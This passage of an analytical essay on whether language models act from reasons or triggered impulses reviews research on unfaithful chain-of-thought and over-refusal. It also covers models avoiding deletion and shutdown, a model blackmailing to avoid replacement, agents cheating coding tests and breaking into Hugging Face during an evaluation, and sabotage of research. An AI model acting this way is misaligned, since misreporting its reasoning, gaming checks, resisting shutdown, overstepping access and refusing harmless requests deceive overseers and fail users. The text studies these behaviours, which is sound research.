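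Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of adding when it predicted answers directly. This is much like Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model's explanation is a plausible theory of how one adds, and would accurately describe how a schoolchild does it.

The model was wrong about its method, as a fielder may be wrong about how she judges a high ball, but it is less clear that it was wrong about its reason. The reason to answer 95 is that 36 and 59 add up to 95, and the two paths track that fact just as carrying does. A model can therefore misdescribe its mechanism and still correctly describe what its answer depends on.

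The same researchers describe a second, worse case. They asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but its written working gave the value as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Inside the network, the user's answer influenced the 0.8, which the model had apparently chosen because it would lead to 4. The model presented the calculation as its reason for answering 4, but the answer depended on what the user had said.

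Models, like people, can sometimes describe how they weigh considerations. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment similar in design to the one on homes and films. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights, and the models could then report those weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models could not have derived them from general knowledge of what people want in a flat. They might still have inferred the weights by imagining a few choices and noting which option they would pick, rather than by introspection, but their reports would be informative either way.

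### Written reasoning as gloss and as computation

An explanation that a model writes after answering can't have produced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it may have helped produce it, but the model might also have given the same answer without it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried to distinguish these possibilities by editing the chain of thought and letting the model continue from the edited version.

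| Edit to the written reasoning | What to expect if the answer depends on its content |
|---|---|
| Cut it short | The answer changes when a necessary step is missing |
| Insert a mistake | The answer follows the mistake |
| Paraphrase it | The answer stays the same |
| Replace it with meaningless filler of the same length | Accuracy falls to the level without reasoning |

The models' dependence on their reasoning varied widely by task. On some sets of questions, the answer rarely changed however much of the reasoning Lanham and colleagues removed, while on others it changed often. The benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from its exact wording, since paraphrasing did little harm, or from the extra computation that a longer text allows, since filler text helped little. *Lie to Me* likewise treats faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so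 no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is.

Editing a model's reasoning has a weakness as a test, because the model must continue from words it did not choose. If it corrects an inserted mistake, its answer stays the same and the reasoning seems not to have affected it, although the model was evidently using the text. If it follows the insertion, the text can influence the answer, but perhaps only because the inserted sentence gave it a new recommendation. The grid agent in the belief-action experiment often changed even a settled preference when its reasoning recommended another move.

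Passing the test doesn't make an explanation faithful either. In the cosine example, changing 0.8 to 0.6 in the working would probably change the answer from 4 to 3. The answer depends on the written step, but that step depends on the user's remark, which doesn't appear in the working. So an experimenter also has to check what produced the reasoning.

### Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts

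If a model's answer is already determined before it writes anything, its activations might show this. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a test of this by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the reasoning began did as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than that model.

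So the network holds information about its use of the hint that its text does not convey, at least to this reader. The reasoning may still affect the choice, because a choice can be predictable before it is settled. We can predict that a careful shopper will buy the cheaper of two identical tins, but she still chooses it by comparing the prices. A probe might also predict the use of the hint by detecting that the question is hard for the model, rather than by detecting a decision, since models may rely on hints more when they are uncertain.

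A stronger test would change the early activations and check whether the final answer changes while the reasoning stays the same. Another would focus on questions where the model's immediate answer differs from the one it gives after reasoning. On easy questions the two answers agree whether or not the reasoning had any effect, so a high agreement rate over a whole test set is weak evidence about the questions where the model needed to reason.

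The mismatch between what a network has computed and what it reports could also arise before any text appears. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* looks for this mismatch using mathematics problems, some of which have no solution. It separates a direction in the activations that carries the model's knowledge of whether a problem is solvable from a direction tied to what the model is going to say about it, and examines how well the second reflects the first. If the two can diverge, training a model to write more candidly might change the second without changing the first, though only intervening on each could establish that.

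### Tasks that need the reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that hint tests make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. If the task is too hard for a single pass, the model has to write out intermediate results in order to use them. When the researchers made the behaviour they were looking for difficult enough to require written reasoning, the models' reasoning revealed it much more reliably. The models could learn to disguise it, but they needed considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

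This seems right, and it means that a 25% rate of admitting to using simple hints is a poor guide to whether an agent could carry out a long, complicated scheme without writing about it. But an agent that has to write out every step needed to reach a goal can still omit why it pursues that goal. Kant's shopkeeper may need pencil and paper to work out a fair price, and his sums would faithfully record how he reached it, but nobody could tell from them whether he cared about fairness or custom.

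As models improve, they may do in a single pass what earlier models had to write down. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports decreased monitorability, which means that a reader can tell less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Monitorability can decrease without a loss of faithfulness, since a brief text may be accurate and still reveal little. The decrease is a reason not to assume that findings from 2025 models hold for newer ones.

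### Inferring motives from an agent's records

Investigators sometimes have to attribute a motive after the event, without a controlled comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in a report published in August. It judged that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

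Both motives would explain the break-in, so the break-in alone isn't evidence for one over the other. The agents' written reasoning is, but only if it is faithful on this point, and the hint tests are a reason for caution about that. The messages the agents sent one another are a somewhat different kind of evidence. If other agents acted on a message, its content helped cause what they did, whatever moved the agent that wrote it.

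Better evidence would come from actions that only one of the motives explains. An agent that wants the answers has no further use for the scorer once it has them, but one that wants to understand the scorer should keep examining it. Even then, the agent might want to understand the scorer in order to get a higher score, so the motive METR identified would serve a further one. The word "primarily" also allows for mixed motives, and hundreds of agents may not all have had the same one.

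## Refusals, aversions and emotion-like states as possible impulses

Training gives language models dispositions that resemble human ones. Models decline some requests, avoid some outcomes, and write as if they were cheerful or desperate. In a person, any of these could be an impulse, or it could be a response to a reason, as when someone recoils from something because it is dangerous. Each disposition in a model could also be either, depending on whether it changes when the reasons change or appears whenever some trigger does.

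### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train chatbots to decline requests that would help someone cause harm. Some models also decline harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Researchers call this over-refusal. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, pairs handwritten questions of this kind with similar unsafe ones. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 prompts.

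Such questions let researchers vary the cue and the reason separately, as in the two-by-two design described earlier. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 100% for harmful requests with or without alarming words, 59% for harmless requests with alarming words, and 8% for plain harmless ones. Harm therefore added ½ [(100 − 59) + (100 − 8)] = 66.5 percentage points on average, and alarming words added ½ [(100 − 100) + (59 − 8)] = 25.5. Refusal depended mostly on harm, but also on the words. The alarming harmless requests came from XSTest and were written to provoke refusals, so the 59% does not estimate the refusal rate for everyday questions. The calculation may also understate the effect of the words, because the refusal rate for harmful requests was already 100% without them.

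In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) inserted only one unrelated word associated with harm, such as "bomb", into each of 321 harmful requests. Without the added word, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused these requests only 39% of the time on average, so refusals had room to rise. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model which word had got into the request by accident. Even where the model named the right word with a probability above 0.9, putting that word at the end of the request raised refusals by 33 points. When they gave a set of 130 requests to eight models, the rise ranged from 10 to 49 points.

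The extra word looks like a pure cue, since it did not make the request any more harmful, but another of their experiments complicates this. They added words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, choosing the ten words that pushed its internal state furthest towards refusal. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so it may have misread the request and refused what it thought the user was asking for. If so, it may still have acted for a reason, as a person does when she leaves at four because a stopped clock shows five.

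How often current models over-refuse depends heavily on what people ask them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of the harmless requests in its own test. Its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 puts that model's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. But on the harmless tier of *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time. That tier has only 12 prompts, each given to each model five times, so the rates describe a narrow area. These refusals might even be reasoned caution, since a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon could outweigh the value of an answer. Testing this would require pairs of questions that share the same technical vocabulary but differ greatly in their potential for harm.

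A refusal may also come from a filter rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal benchmarks as nearly saturated, so they no longer separate current models well. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, an input classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts, and the model itself refused 790. The classifier blocked 517 of the 5,914 prompts that outside sources had labelled harmless.

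*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Fable 5 refused almost all of a benchmark on rare diseases and three other models refused none of it. Every refusal was an automatic block that returned no text. On a second medical benchmark, 39 of the 305 blocked responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model was evidently answering those questions when the filter stopped it. Counting such blocks as the model's own refusals would attribute the filter's behavior to the model.

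### Harmfulness apart from refusal

A model that refuses a harmless request may have judged the request harmful, or it may have refused without making that judgement. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in the activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers between the request and the model's reply.

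At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then measured which average a new request was closer to:

*s* = cos(*h*, refused harmful) − cos(*h*, answered harmless)

Here *h* is the activation for the new request, and the cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. A positive *s* means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had a negative score at the end of the request, where they resembled other harmless requests, and a positive score just before the reply, where they resembled other refused ones.

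This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They added to each harmless request a question whose right answer was "No", such as whether the request could cause harm. Adding the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while adding the direction associated with refusal left it at "No". The first direction therefore seems to change the model's judgement of the request. The second result is harder to interpret, because a refusal can also begin with "No". The model may still have judged the request harmless, or it may have been declining to answer.

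On this evidence, some over-refusals resemble the chess positions in which Leela computes the winning move and plays another, because the network holds information that would favour answering but refuses anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives a reason to doubt how separate that information is from the refusal. It compares 38 ways of reading harmfulness from a model's internals with simply checking whether the model refuses. Every reading that detected harm better than the refusals did was coupled to the model's decision to refuse. A supposed reading of harmfulness may therefore partly be a reading of the coming refusal. The comparison covers only the detection of harmful requests, so it does not show what a model represents when it wrongly refuses a harmless one.

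### Avoiding deletion in the final round

Refusal is a disposition that developers intend. Some models also avoid outcomes that affect themselves, which may be a side effect of training. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested for this avoidance with a game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the stated goal of getting as many as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty on a scale from 0 to 10, which is either deletion, shutdown, human oversight, less computing power or restricted capabilities. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time.

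They asked eight models each question 50 times at every level of the scale and fitted a curve to the answers:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁ × level

where *p* is the probability of picking 3. The model is equally likely to pick 3 or give it up at the level −β₀/β₁, which they call the switching point. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the switching point for deletion was 4.5. It took the points as long as the chance of deletion was below 50%.

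Level 0 is the most informative part of the design, because the question still mentions the penalty but says there won't be one. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 at level 0 of the deletion game but at no higher level, so the word "deleted" alone did not deter it. In the shutdown game, GPT-4o's fitted slope of −0.40 and switching point of −5.56 give a β₀ of about −2.2, which means it had only about a 10% probability of picking 3 at level 0. It passed up a free point because the question mentioned a shutdown that was not going to happen, which is close to a textbook case of a cue acting without a reason.

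Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and game, three of which involved deletion. They found no trade-off at all in 26 combinations. Where models did avoid penalties, they may have done so because a deleted or disabled model cannot earn points later. The researchers tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. Models that avoided a penalty only to protect future points should then have stopped avoiding it.

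| Model | What happened in the final round |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost no change, with slightly stronger avoidance of deletion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Deletion switching point moved from 0.50 to 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Oversight switching point fell from 7.34 to 3.82, so it avoided oversight more |
| GPT-5 | Deletion and shutdown still had a significant effect, but restricted capabilities did not |

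The avoidance of deletion persisted after the game no longer gave a reason for it. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities lost statistical significance in the final-round test, but this may be only because the test had 10 answers per level instead of 50. The slope moved only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the result doesn't clearly show that this aversion responded to the reason.

Training may have left the models with an aversion triggered by the prospect of deletion. Or the models may treat deletion as bad in itself, which would still be a reason to avoid it in the final round. Persistence only rules out the reason that the experimenter removed, just as a shopkeeper who keeps his prices fair after fairness stops being profitable shows only that profit wasn't his reason. The final round may not have fully removed even that reason. The original question never mentioned later rounds, so the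 models may have had little expectation of future points to begin with, and a deleted model also cannot help anyone after the game. A model might also pick the answer that its training text makes likely for an AI in a story, whatever its own dispositions.

It would be a better test to tell the model that it will be deleted whichever number it picks, so that avoiding 3 no longer protects it. A model that still gave up the points could not be doing so to survive. The models tested are all at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

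### A preference left by a hidden state

Questions about deletion use words that appear many times in the stories and articles a model was trained on. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave a model a choice that used no such words. They built a steering direction from the difference between the model's activations on passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and on passages about bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They then told the model that it was visiting two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and had it describe each zone six times. They steered it during its visits to one zone but not to the other. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

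Models tended to choose the zone in which they had received positive steering. This is unsurprising, because steering made the descriptions more cheerful and the model could read them when it chose. To remove this influence, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then ran the finished text through it again and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. The text was now the same in every condition. The only difference was in the intermediate results that a language model stores for each token and uses when it processes later ones.

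They measured the preference as *m* = ln *p*(steered zone) − ln *p*(other zone), and the effect of steering as *m* minus its value for the same text without steering. For example, if a model favors neither zone without steering (*m* = 0), but gives the steered zone a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 with steering, the effect is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The effect followed the sign of the steering and grew with its strength. It was robust in five of the seven open models they tested, and weaker or less consistent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect, so the steering had not simply made one name more likely to appear. Steering for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor changed choices less.

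The effect was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B. It was small after training on sample conversations and emerged mainly in the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to train the model to favour the better one. The direction for good and bad states hardly changed between these stages. Preference training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to choice, much as learning connects a bird's visual state to pecking in Dretske's example.

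Nothing about the favoured zone made it better, so the choice had a cause but no normative reason, and it looks like an impulse the experimenter planted. But the model may also have acted on a false impression that the zone was good, as Sandis thinks a shopper may choose stockings that only seem smoother. Consistent with this second reading, when the text described visits by someone called Maya, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits. The state apparently works as information about the zone rather than a record of how the model felt.

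This information is strange, however, because the model also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose the steered one. Believing that a restaurant is good is no reason to expect a stranger who knows nothing about it to pick it. A further test would be to tell the model that the favoured zone has since flooded. If the hidden state still raised that zone's probability by the same amount, it would be pushing the model toward the zone regardless of the reasons.

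In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool that cancelled the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under steering in random directions, and 4–5% under positive steering. It did not reliably seek out positive steering. Berg and Kaiser take the cancellations as a sign that the model acts to escape a negative state, though they leave open whether it experiences anything. But the model could read what it had written under the steering. It may have cancelled the steering because the gloomy, laboured text was poor work, which is a good reason for an assistant to do so.

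### Fear and danger

An emotion is not always an impulse. Someone who steps back from a cliff edge out of fear may be responding to the danger and doing exactly what she has reason to do. Her fear is reasonable if it grows with the danger and fades behind a strong railing. Arpaly's chemistry student, who quits because of a restlessness she ignores when she deliberates, is similar. To show the same in a model, researchers would have to find an internal state that varies with the danger itself rather than with alarming words, and show that this state changes the model's behavior in a way that suits the danger.

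Part of this evidence exists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters with 171 different emotions and extracted a direction in its activations for each emotion. They then gave it a message from a user who had taken some Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less. Alarming vocabulary cannot explain the change, because the rest of the message stayed the same. The larger number itself could still have caused it, so the test is more convincing if it includes quantities for which a larger number is safer.

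The directions also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

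It is less clear whether that influence suits the situation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests in which an early version of the same model learned that it was about to be replaced and knew a secret it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It did so 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it, although the situation, and so the reasons for and against blackmail, stayed the same. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but at high levels the model instead revealed the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. That resembles an impulse, because revealing the secret did not serve the goal that blackmail would have served.

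Reducing the activity of the "nervous" direction made blackmail more frequent too. In this case, the emotion-like state seems to have kept the model from doing something it had strong reason not to do. Such states therefore don't always interfere with acting on reasons.

Steering can't show what normally sets off such a state, but Anthropic's coding experiments give better evidence. The model was given tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" direction grew more active after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests, even though the program still did not work in general. On that task, the state followed the test results rather than the success they were supposed to measure. Steering towards "desperate" also increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so someone reading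 it could have missed the influence.

### Examples of good conduct and explanations of it

If trained dispositions can depend on triggers, developers might do better to teach a model why an action is right. The clearest evidence of such a trigger in Anthropic's own training comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a staged dilemma when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, even though a different name is not a reason for sabotage. The researchers attribute the misconduct mainly to safety training that consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model almost never had tools available. Adding descriptions of tools to that training reduced the misconduct, even though the users' requests stayed the same and did not call for the tools.

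Training on transcripts of good conduct alone did little to reduce misconduct, while transcripts with more ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of staged temptations, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered too. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have.

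Li and colleagues trained a model first on many documents explaining the principles it should follow, then on sample conversations. They compared this with deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They adapted that method's first stage, in which the model learns from sample conversations that include such reasoning. They tested both approaches in a scenario where an email agent discovers it may be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it.

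| Model | Starting rate of misconduct | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents on the principles, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Explained principles generalised better in these tests, and much better for Qwen2.5-32B. The advantage can disappear with more data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 sample conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents.

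Explanations are also longer than bare rules, so the extra detail might account for the improvement. Li and colleagues checked this by giving models five rules alone, the same rules with explanations, or the same rules with enough subrules to match the length of the explanations. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. The rate of such reinterpretation in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

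These gains might come from responding to the reasons or from a broader habit. A model that had learned to back away from anything resembling an ethical dilemma would also score well, because the tests measure only whether it avoids misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Pairing the tests with similar cases in which the usually wrong action is right would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, the email agent might normally be forbidden to send a file outside the company, but in the matched case the owner has properly authorised its release. A model that understands why the rule exists should then send the file, while one with a habit of caution would withhold it.

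A similar test could apply to the model that learned to prefer cheap cheese because it is affordable. A general liking for low prices would also explain its later preference for other cheap things. Suppose it has to recommend either cheap boots that last one winter or boots that cost twice as much and last ten. If affordability is its reason, it should recommend the expensive pair, which costs less per winter.
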